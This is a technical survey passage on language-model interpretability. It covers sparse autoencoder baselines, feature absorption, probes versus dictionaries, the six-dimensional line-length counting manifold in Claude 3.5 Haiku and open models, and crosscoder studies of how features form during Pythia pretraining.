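Heap and colleagues randomized the language model, while Korznikov and colleagues randomized only parts of the autoencoder. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, so the autoencoder could learn only when to use each direction. In another, the encoder directions stayed random, which fixed in advance what each feature would mostly respond to. In a milder version, the decoder directions could change, but their cosine similarity with the starting values had to stay at 0.8 or higher.

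The mild version did nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder. For one common design, it captured 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained one. For another, its average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also did at least as well in an editing test, which involves changing features so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but doesn't change its answer about which language people there speak.

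These directions can learn more than "nearly random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature would be a strong match.

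The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and their results were mixed. Random decoder directions captured only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained dictionary. But when the researchers used the single best feature to classify texts by topic, language or sentiment, random decoder directions matched the trained ones at 70% accuracy, and a random encoder reached 65%. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

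Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not rejecting dictionaries in general. They suggest that any new design should have to clearly beat these baselines.

### Why "short" didn't count as starting with S

Even a feature that seems to have an obvious meaning can have gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to a word's first letter, which is easy to check. A feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary responded to most words that start with S, but not to "short". Gemma could still spell the word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead and supplied information about its first letter.

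The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). The activation for "short" is then (1, 1), because the word also starts with S. A dictionary with those two directions needs both features at a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the second direction is instead (0.71, 0.71), the autoencoder can leave the S feature off and get the same reconstruction from the second feature alone, at a strength of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ.

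Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They reproduced it with artificial data made from four features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another, as "short" does with "starts with S".

In the real dictionary, the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually was, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction. Removing the feature made Gemma worse at naming the first letter, but removing only the part perpendicular to the probe's direction had no significant effect.

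Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones. Changing the size of the dictionary or the number of active features didn't eliminate it. This would be a particular problem for a feature meant to warn of deception, because it could be inactive in cases that have a more specific feature.

Absorption differs from the feature splitting in the one-layer transformer. One Gemma dictionary had separate features for words beginning with a lowercase L and an uppercase L, which together covered the letter well. This kind of splitting is easy to understand, but the number of features then depends on the dictionary. In Claude, the smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

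Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for smaller parts inside features by training a second autoencoder on the directions of an existing dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. If a larger dictionary has more specific features and those features have parts, then no dictionary size gives the one correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that even autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if their random starting weights differ.

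These results mean that a dictionary is one way of dividing up the model's activations, and that the number of features in it isn't the number of concepts the model has learned. The model can still represent San Francisco even if there is no correct number of San Francisco features.

### Cheaper ways to probe and steer

Chanin and colleagues also compared their first-letter features with linear probes trained on labeled words. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries performed as well as the probes. Dictionaries that allowed few active features tended to miss words that began with a given letter, and those that allowed many tended to flag words that didn't.

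Three studies from 2025 found similar weaknesses on more practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes based on dictionary features where they might be expected to help, such as when labels were scarce or noisy, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. On AxBench, a benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, prompting a model steered it better than any method that changed its activations. Mean-difference directions were among the best at detecting concepts, and dictionary features were not competitive at steering or detection. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than dictionary features did, and their team made research on dictionaries a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues count results like these among the main reasons to doubt the method.

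Templeton and colleagues had made a small comparison with a result more favorable to features. For several features, they built a mean-difference direction from the same few example texts that had led them to the feature. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the passages that activated them, and most failed to steer Claude as intended. However, a mean difference from a handful of texts is very noisy, and the researchers limit their conclusion to cases with few examples.

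The results of these comparisons are more consistent than they seem. If someone already knows the concept and has enough labeled examples, a probe or a prompt usually takes fewer resources and is more accurate. A dictionary needs no labels and may reveal a concept nobody was looking for, like the inner-conflict feature. Benchmarks that begin with a list of concepts don't measure this ability to find unexpected ones.

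### Dictionaries in 2026

By 2026, researchers no longer considered good reconstructions and readable descriptions enough. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for dictionaries, includes one for absorption. Its version of the absorption test also detects partial absorption, where the main feature is active but too weak and other features make up the difference. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (June 2026) still used the first-letter test to compare a new design with ordinary dictionaries on GPT-2, and extended the test to families of concepts.

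Dictionaries also had practical uses. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire described a system that uses probes on dictionary features to detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. Researchers also used dictionaries to split activations into parts and test those parts, as Tiwari and colleagues did in their study of truthfulness in Gemma.

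## Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned books often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a language model has to track how many characters the current line holds. Researchers found such a count in a single LSTM cell in 2015. Other researchers found one in 2025 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where the count follows a curve through six dimensions. This curve doesn't fit the usual description of a feature as one direction that is more or less active.

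### A cell that ran down

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in Linux source code. To see what a cell did, they colored each character by the cell's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slightly with every character until the next line break. Another cell was on only inside quotation marks. Others responded to comments, to the parentheses after an "if", or to how far a block of code was indented. Only about 5% of cells had a role that a person could recognize this way.

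In one example, the quotation cell kept its value for about 230 characters, although the training procedure traced errors back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell formed on short quotations and then worked on longer ones too. Their best network predicted better than a program that used statistics about the preceding 20 characters, most clearly on special characters that require a longer memory to predict. The network therefore used distant text, but the colors can't show that it did so through these cells.

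A single cell can represent the count only coarsely. If its value falls evenly from 1 to −1 over 80 characters, neighboring counts differ by only 0.025. Counting is also harder for Claude than for the LSTM, which receives one character at a time and can subtract the same amount at each step. Claude receives tokens of varying length, so it has to determine each token's length and add it to the count.

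### Does the next word fit?

Here are two lines of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters:

```
a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and
dedicated to the proposition that all
```

The second line has 37 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "men", would bring it to 41, so a line break should come first. The prompt doesn't state the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

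They first fitted a linear probe for the number of characters since the last break. After layer 1 it reached an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that Claude stores the count along a straight line. But a probe can get such a score from a curve. Suppose a model stores the count n as a point on a helix:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{75},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{75},\ \frac{n}{75}\right)$$

A probe that multiplies the third coordinate by 75 recovers n exactly, so its R² is 1. It ignores the first two coordinates, in which the point circles twice as n goes from 0 to 150. A high R² means that the value along some direction rises steadily with the count, but the count may affect other directions too.

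Claude has features that respond to the number of characters so far in a line. Gurnee and colleagues found them in a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. In one prompt, two features were active on the last word. One responded to counts of about 35 to 55 characters and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. The researchers searched for similar features and found ten, which together covered the line in overlapping ranges that grew wider toward its end. They compare these features to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

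They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance between these averages, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. For most counts, two of the ten features were active, and mixing the active features in changing proportions traced nearly the same curve. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. One number, the count, is enough to describe a position on this curve, but the curve itself needs several dimensions.

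### Adding, rotating and comparing

Claude's token embeddings encode each token's length. In the first layer, several attention heads use these lengths to estimate the number of characters in the line so far. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends only to the last line break. Later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that attends to the break for the first four tokens outputs an estimate of about 16 characters during that time. Once the break is out of its range, the head outputs a higher estimate, adjusted for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

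Each head switches at a different point, and its output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the heads' outputs is curved. The estimate from five of these heads had an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads from the first two layers raised it to 0.97.

Claude must next compare the count with the line width, which it stores at the line-break tokens, on a similar curve. An attention head makes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most where their dot product is highest. Imagine that a count i lies on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees and a width k at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the count by another 10 degrees, the dot product is

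$$q\cdot k = \cos(2k - 2i - 10^\circ)$$

The head attends most strongly to the line break when k − i = 5, meaning five characters remain in the line. The same rotation works whether the line is 40 or 120 characters wide.

With only one dimension, a head could do little more than multiply the character count by the line width. For a width of 40 with five characters left, the product is 35 × 40 = 1,400. For a width of 120 with half the line still empty, it is 60 × 120 = 7,200, so no threshold on the product would detect the end of the line at every width.

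Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that perform such a rotation in more dimensions. These boundary heads usually come in groups of about three, and each head in a group has its own offset. One head alone gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the sum of three heads' outputs distinguishes counts across the whole range.

Claude then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. In the study's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has 42, which leaves eight. The likely continuation, "aluminum" with a period, needs ten, including the space before it. Near the end of the network, Claude represents the space left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. The two values therefore work like coordinates, here (8, 10), and a straight boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

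To test this on real text, the researchers used a boundary calculated from averages. Given one place that needed a line break and one that didn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because Claude doesn't always guess the next word. A more thorough method would move the probability of every word too long for the line to the line break, but Claude doesn't seem to do this.

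### Changing and fooling the count

Removing the six-dimensional count space from one early layer greatly increased Claude's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. This effect is more specific than that of most ablations, since general damage to the network would have raised the loss on all tokens.

In the "aluminum" example, the researchers also changed the count itself. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count c:

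$$\tilde h = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Changing the stored count in three early layers, at the last two tokens, altered whether Claude broke the line, even when the change was confined to the six dimensions. The visible text stayed the same, so Claude's decision depended on the stored count.

Understanding the mechanism also helped the researchers fool the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they also attend to the string "@@". There, "@@" separates the location of a change from the code that follows, so it can make sense to start counting from it. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and Claude no longer predicted the line break reliably.

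They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mainly symbols from code, such as ">>" and "}}". These also tended to draw the most attention away from the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues call these cases visual illusions, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The cases are good evidence for the proposed mechanism because the researchers predicted an error from the behavior of the attention heads and then observed it.

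The study doesn't explain how Claude combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

### Why the curve ripples

A model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction, at right angles to all the others. This would take 150 dimensions, and 42 would be as different from 43 as from 120, so a small error in the count would be as serious as a large one. Putting all the counts on one line would take a single dimension, but the largest would be 149 steps from the smallest. Transformers also rescale their activations before each layer, which removes most differences in length and leaves mainly differences in angle.

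A circle keeps every count at the same length and puts neighbors close together. Adding a second circle that turns twice as fast makes the counts easier to tell apart. A count at angle θ then has the vector

$$v(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta)$$

and the similarity of two counts an angle Δ apart is ½(cos Δ + cos 2Δ).

| Angle between two counts | Similarity on one circle | Similarity with the second circle |
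|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.50 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

With the second circle, similarity drops faster at first, so the model can distinguish nearby counts better. The similarity then becomes negative and rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, in Claude's count vectors. It appears as ripples in the curve in the six-dimensional space.

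"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" derives the ripples from a simple goal: the vector for each count should be similar to those for neighboring counts and at right angles to all others. This is possible with 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions has ripples, and so did the curve in a simulation where points on a sphere attracted their neighbors and repelled the rest. In this sense a rippled curve is optimal, though both calculations used a closed circle instead of a line with two ends. Neither calculation reproduces the way Claude's features cover wider ranges at higher counts.

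### Features with more than one dimension

The ten count features are still directions, and adding them up reproduces the curve well, so the curve is consistent with the idea that models build their activations from directions. It also shows that a single projection may not capture a whole property. A researcher who steered along the probe's direction alone would push the activation off the curve, to a point that may not correspond to any count.

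Bricken and colleagues had worried that a dictionary might keep dividing such a curve into smaller and smaller pieces. In Claude, dictionaries of different sizes divided it into very similar ranges, although some features also split by line width. The dictionary was essential to the discovery, because the researchers had first tried probes and patching without it and made little progress, as they were looking for the wrong quantities. But the dictionary gave them dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could tell the features' roles apart only by testing them on specially wrapped text.

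Other multidimensional features were already known. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) extended the definition of a feature to cover properties that need several dimensions at once. Using sparse autoencoders, they found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday and Sunday are about 51 degrees to either side and have the same first coordinate, so the second is needed to tell them apart. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months.

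Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) complicate that last claim in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating halfway around the month circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month.

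The sum appears in layer 18, but the circle for the answer doesn't appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25. The model does the addition with different circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. These periods suit decimal numbers, but the model uses the same circles for hours and weekdays. A clear geometric shape in a model is therefore a poor guide to how the model calculates.

Seven points can also lie on a circle without the space between them meaning anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested Engels and colleagues' view that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with late Monday lying slightly toward Tuesday. The paper used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a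 separate direction for early and late changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Moving around the circle in an early layer also changed the model's behavior in steps, slightly near each day and rapidly between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states, and they leave continuous quantities for later work. The case for a continuous curve is stronger in Claude, because its character counts fill their curve much more densely than seven days fill a circle, and its features overlap.

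### The curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so in 2026 several groups looked for the curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and found a smooth curve in most of the models it tested. The table gives the layer where a linear probe predicted the character count best.

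| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Correct line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% | 63% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% | 12–20% (all sizes) |

Unlike in Claude, the count was never clearest in the first two layers. The probes were also less accurate, and three components were usually enough, compared with six for Claude's curve. The test text may explain some of these differences. Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths, but T-Tech limited every line to 150 characters. The count and the remaining space therefore always added up to 150, so a probe could not distinguish the two.

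The largest GPT-2 got 19.7% of the breaks right, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size doesn't explain which models can do the task. T-Tech suspects that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more. A readable count also isn't enough for a model to do the task well. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², but the larger one gets nearly twice as many breaks right.

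T-Tech read the count but did not intervene on it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) did both in Llama-3.1-8B. It also found a helix in three dimensions, clearest at layer 5. Removing those dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

They then trained the model to bring its count activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where to put line breaks. This reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit of the helix training must have depended on changes it made outside the three dimensions.

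A larger open model has attention heads that closely resemble the boundary heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), two of whom had led the work on Claude, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 tracked how much of the sentence remained. Like Claude's boundary heads, they matched a curve for the current position with a curve for the target length, and the similarities showed the same ringing.

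To find other uses of these heads, the researchers searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output at the end of a sentence of fixed length. These places included the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, table cells and lines of haiku. In most cases no one had stated a length, so the model had to infer it, as Claude does with line width.

The same geometry doesn't appear for every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For the depth of nested brackets and the columns of a table, one principal component accounted for over 90% of the variance between averages. They count this as a replication of the curve, but points with that much of their variance along one component lie close to a straight line. In one Gemma model, the averages for bracket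 depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, so the component may mostly separate depth 0 from the rest.

The size of numbers in text showed no orderly curve in any of the models. Probes read code indentation equally well in Qwen and Gemma, but Qwen's attention heads rearranged the representation of indentation much more than Gemma's did. Different models may therefore use different methods to handle the same quantity.

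### When the curve appears in training

Chaudhari (*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, ICML 2026) followed the curve from the start of training in a small transformer that learned to predict line breaks in artificial text with one fixed width. The counting curve emerged during an abrupt change in training, at the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count space had no effect early on, but it did more and more damage to the model's predictions as the curve took shape. This suggests that the model came to depend on the curve while the curve was forming.

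Chaudhari attributes the abrupt change to a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but curves downward in at least one direction. Training can make little progress there until the weights start moving in such a direction. During the change, the updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downward along one direction, as expected when training leaves a saddle. Starting from smaller random weights made the change slower.

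## Features tracked during pretraining

Chaudhari could follow the counting curve from the start of training because the transformer was small and trained for the purpose. For larger models, researchers depend on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developers saved during training. Most developers release only the finished model, but each Pythia model comes with 154 public checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. Each step uses about 2 million tokens, so step 500 corresponds to about a billion tokens and the whole run to about 286 billion.

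It is hard to track features by training a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and comparing the dictionaries, because the numbering of features is arbitrary and even two dictionaries for the same model differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on activations from the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as found again if another dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, and some features reappeared in almost none. Those unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions, but they still make checkpoints harder to compare. If a feature is missing from a later checkpoint's dictionary, the model may have lost it, or the new autoencoder may have failed to find it. The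 model may also have kept the property but moved it to a new direction.

### One code for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. It runs the same text through each checkpoint c, takes the activations x_c, and combines them into a single list of feature activations f:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_e^c x_c + b_e\Big), \qquad x'_c = W_d^c f + b_d^c$$

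The list f is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own decoder W_d^c. Feature number 212 is therefore active on the same tokens throughout, while its direction d_i^c (column i of the decoder) can change. Training minimizes

$$L=\sum_c \lVert x_c-x'_c\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert$$

The penalty now depends on the length of each direction (the decoder norm). If a checkpoint doesn't represent a property, a nonzero direction for that property's feature would add both error and penalty at that checkpoint, so training pushes the length toward zero.

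Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 on the word "teachers", and its directions at three checkpoints are (0, 0), (0.3, 0) and (0, 1). It contributes nothing to the first reconstruction, (0.6, 0) to the second and (0, 2) to the third. The lengths 0, 0.3 and 1 show the feature appearing and growing stronger. Its direction also turns by 90 degrees between the second and third checkpoints, so comparing directions would have made those two look unrelated.

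Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked whether these lengths, the decoder norms, measure how well a checkpoint represents a feature. At each checkpoint of Pythia-160M, they trained probes to detect when a feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

A length near zero doesn't prove that a property is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes the problem for a base model and its chat version. If both models represent a concept, the crosscoder can use one feature with a direction of length 1 in each model, or two features that each have a direction of length 1 in only one model. The penalty is 2λ either way when the features have strength 1. In the second case, each feature looks specific to one model even though both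 models represent the concept.

### From word endings to kinds of nouns

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They compared three checkpoints at a time for three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. The main Pythia comparison used checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. The OLMo checkpoints were at 4, 33 and 3,048 billion tokens, and the BLOOM checkpoints at 6, 55 and 341 billion. They chose the final checkpoint of each model and earlier ones where accuracy or the middle-layer activations had changed markedly.

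The test sentences came from collections of grammatical contrasts. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The octopi". In a harder case, "The granddaughters of every customer" needs a plural verb although the nearest noun is singular. Pythia's accuracy on such tests rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level for the rest of training.

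A decoder norm shows that a feature is present but not whether it helps with agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb weakens when the feature is set to zero. If the 4-billion-token checkpoint gives "have" four times the probability of "has", but only twice the probability with a certain feature set to zero, that feature's effect is ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69. If its effect is 0.23 at each of the other two checkpoints, the three effects add up to 1.15. Dividing each effect by this total gives the feature's Relative Indirect Effects (RelIE), which are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so most of the feature's importance is at the middle checkpoint.

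The researchers estimated the effects from gradients to avoid ablating thousands of features one by one, then checked the most important features by ablating them. In Pythia, RelIE had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the ablation results, compared with 0.79 for decoder norms. But RelIE drops the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another looks the same as one that helps at both.

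Here are some of the features that mattered most for agreement in Pythia, with their RelIE values.

| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Nouns in "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
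| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features respond to particular words and endings. The ending "-ists", for example, signals a plural noun, but few nouns have it. By 4 billion tokens the model also relied on a more general feature for plural nouns that refer to people, and the features for endings became less important. The compound-noun feature mattered only at the middle checkpoint. Prepositions became important late, perhaps because they often separate a subject from its verb. Accuracy barely changed between the last two checkpoints, although the features behind it changed a good deal.

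The progression from words to grammar is less orderly than Bayazit and colleagues describe in their summary. Two of the features specific to Pythia's final checkpoint detect line breaks. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at the earliest of the three checkpoints, the reverse of Pythia. The researchers labeled the features by hand without seeing the RelIE values, which kept the expected order from influencing the labels, but they could find no role for many of the features.

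Many of BLOOM's early features were specific to one language, such as one for the English word "that". Others came to cover several languages, including one for words meaning "boss", which probably stood out because the test sentences use that noun often. For each language, the researchers listed the ten features that mattered most for agreement in number. The lists for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped slightly less at 55 billion tokens than at 6 billion, then much more at 341 billion. Hindi shared fewer features with them, and most of the shared ones detected punctuation or parentheses. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so a feature suited to English may be of limited use in Hindi.

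### The first thousand steps

Three checkpoints are too few to show when a feature began to form. Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints each for Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including all 20 public ones before step 10,000. Most features fell into two groups. Features in the first group already existed in the random starting weights, like the single-token features that Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Features in the second group began to form mainly around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times.

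The features' directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's new direction was nearly at right angles to its old one, and it turned only slowly after that. Once a new feature had formed, it usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This doesn't translate to 60% of the training time, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 7% of training.

Simpler features tended to appear first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to whatever follows a particular token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features activate when an earlier token recurs, and they help predict that what followed it the first time will follow it again. This order makes sense, because a model needs information about which token came before which to repeat an earlier sequence. Across features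 in general, the pattern is weak. Claude's complexity ratings for 100 random features had a correlation of only 0.31 with when the features peaked.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, again used separate dictionaries, but matched features by when they were active instead of by direction. They compared seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times as often per training step in the first 1,000 steps as they did afterwards. Some of this difference may come from the method. If every pair of dictionaries disagreed on the same number of features by chance, the rate per step between steps 1,000 and 10,000 would be one ninth of the rate in the first 1,000 steps, because the interval is nine times as long.

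In each model, about 50 features persisted through most of the checkpoints. In the smaller model, 37 of these 51 were already present at step 1,000, when its loss was still above 7 bits per token (it ended near 4). The definition partly explains this early arrival, since a feature had to be stable at four of the last six checkpoints to count as persistent. A more informative result is that the tokens that activated these features were largely settled by step 1,000, while the features' directions were still little closer to their final ones than random directions would be. This fits Ge and colleagues' turning point, and suggests that the model learns which distinctions to make before the directions that represent them stabilize.

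Removing all the persistent features raised the smaller model's loss by 1.3 bits per token. Removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.8 bits, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.75 and 0.2 bits. The persistent features that respond to boundaries between bytes accounted for more of the increase in loss than those with readable meanings.

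### Local geometry in Apertus and Pythia

Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, studied training without trying to identify features. They recorded the activation at the last token of each of a set of short text excerpts. For each excerpt, they found the 1,000 most similar activations among 15,000 reference excerpts and estimated the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which these neighbors spread out. Points along a wire have a dimension of 1 and points on a sheet of paper have a dimension of 2, however many coordinates describe them.

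In the middle layer of the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, a sentence about levels of two drugs in blood plasma had a dimension of about 44, while a chatty sentence about a new record by the band Children of Bodom had a dimension of about 187. Dimension was generally low for text with many common nouns and long words, and high for text with pronouns and explicit subjects. The researchers then measured how well 46 properties of an excerpt, such as its length and share of nouns, predicted its dimension.

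At step 512, these properties predicted little in Pythia's middle layer, with an R² of 0.20. The R² rose to 0.48 by step 8,000 and was between 0.50 and 0.53 at the three later checkpoints. Sentence count mattered most at step 8,000, while nouns, pronouns and word length mattered most later. In Apertus-8B, an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the middle layer's R² was already 0.45 at the first available checkpoint and was 0.44 at the last.

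The results for the two models are consistent, but the Apertus results can't confirm the early date because the first Apertus checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, whereas step 8,000 in Pythia comes after about 16 billion. The Pythia results show that the relation between grammar and geometry formed early and then lasted, but not that any particular grammatical feature did. They also don't show whether the change was sudden, because the study had no checkpoint between steps 512 and 8,000.

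### Arrival, loss and performance

Features can form gradually or suddenly. Ge and colleagues found that the time from a feature's first appearance to its peak varied widely, while *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), an earlier study that used separate autoencoders, found that features for concepts formed gradually. How sudden the change looks also depends on the time scale. A feature that grows steadily from step 1,000 to step 4,000 takes 3,000 updates to form, but it looks like a jump on a plot of the whole run because those updates are only 2% of training.

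The loss falls fastest before most features form. According to Ge and colleagues, the Pythia models first learned how common each token is and how often one token immediately follows another. Early in training, the loss approached the lowest value that these statistics allow, and most new features began to form only after that. These features lowered the loss further, but more slowly, so the size of a drop in loss doesn't reliably indicate how many features formed during it.

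The loss can also stay flat while features form. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) trained transformers on problems such as addition and multiplication, where the loss stalls and then drops abruptly. Probes could read some useful intermediate results from the models before the drop. In the runs with the most compute, many of these results had become harder to read again, possibly because the models had found another way to represent them. In Chaudhari's line-counting transformer, by contrast, the curve and the accuracy emerged together.

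*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* measures more directly when the loss acts on a concept. At 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, the researchers found the directions that a probe uses for a concept, such as part of speech, and calculated what share of the loss gradient's squared length lies along them. This gradient shows how changes in the activations would affect the loss. If the directions span 1% of the dimensions, a random gradient would have a share of about 1%, so a share of 4% is four times as much and scores log₂ 4 = 2. The paper's measure, Concept Energy, is this score minus the score for a probe trained on random labels.

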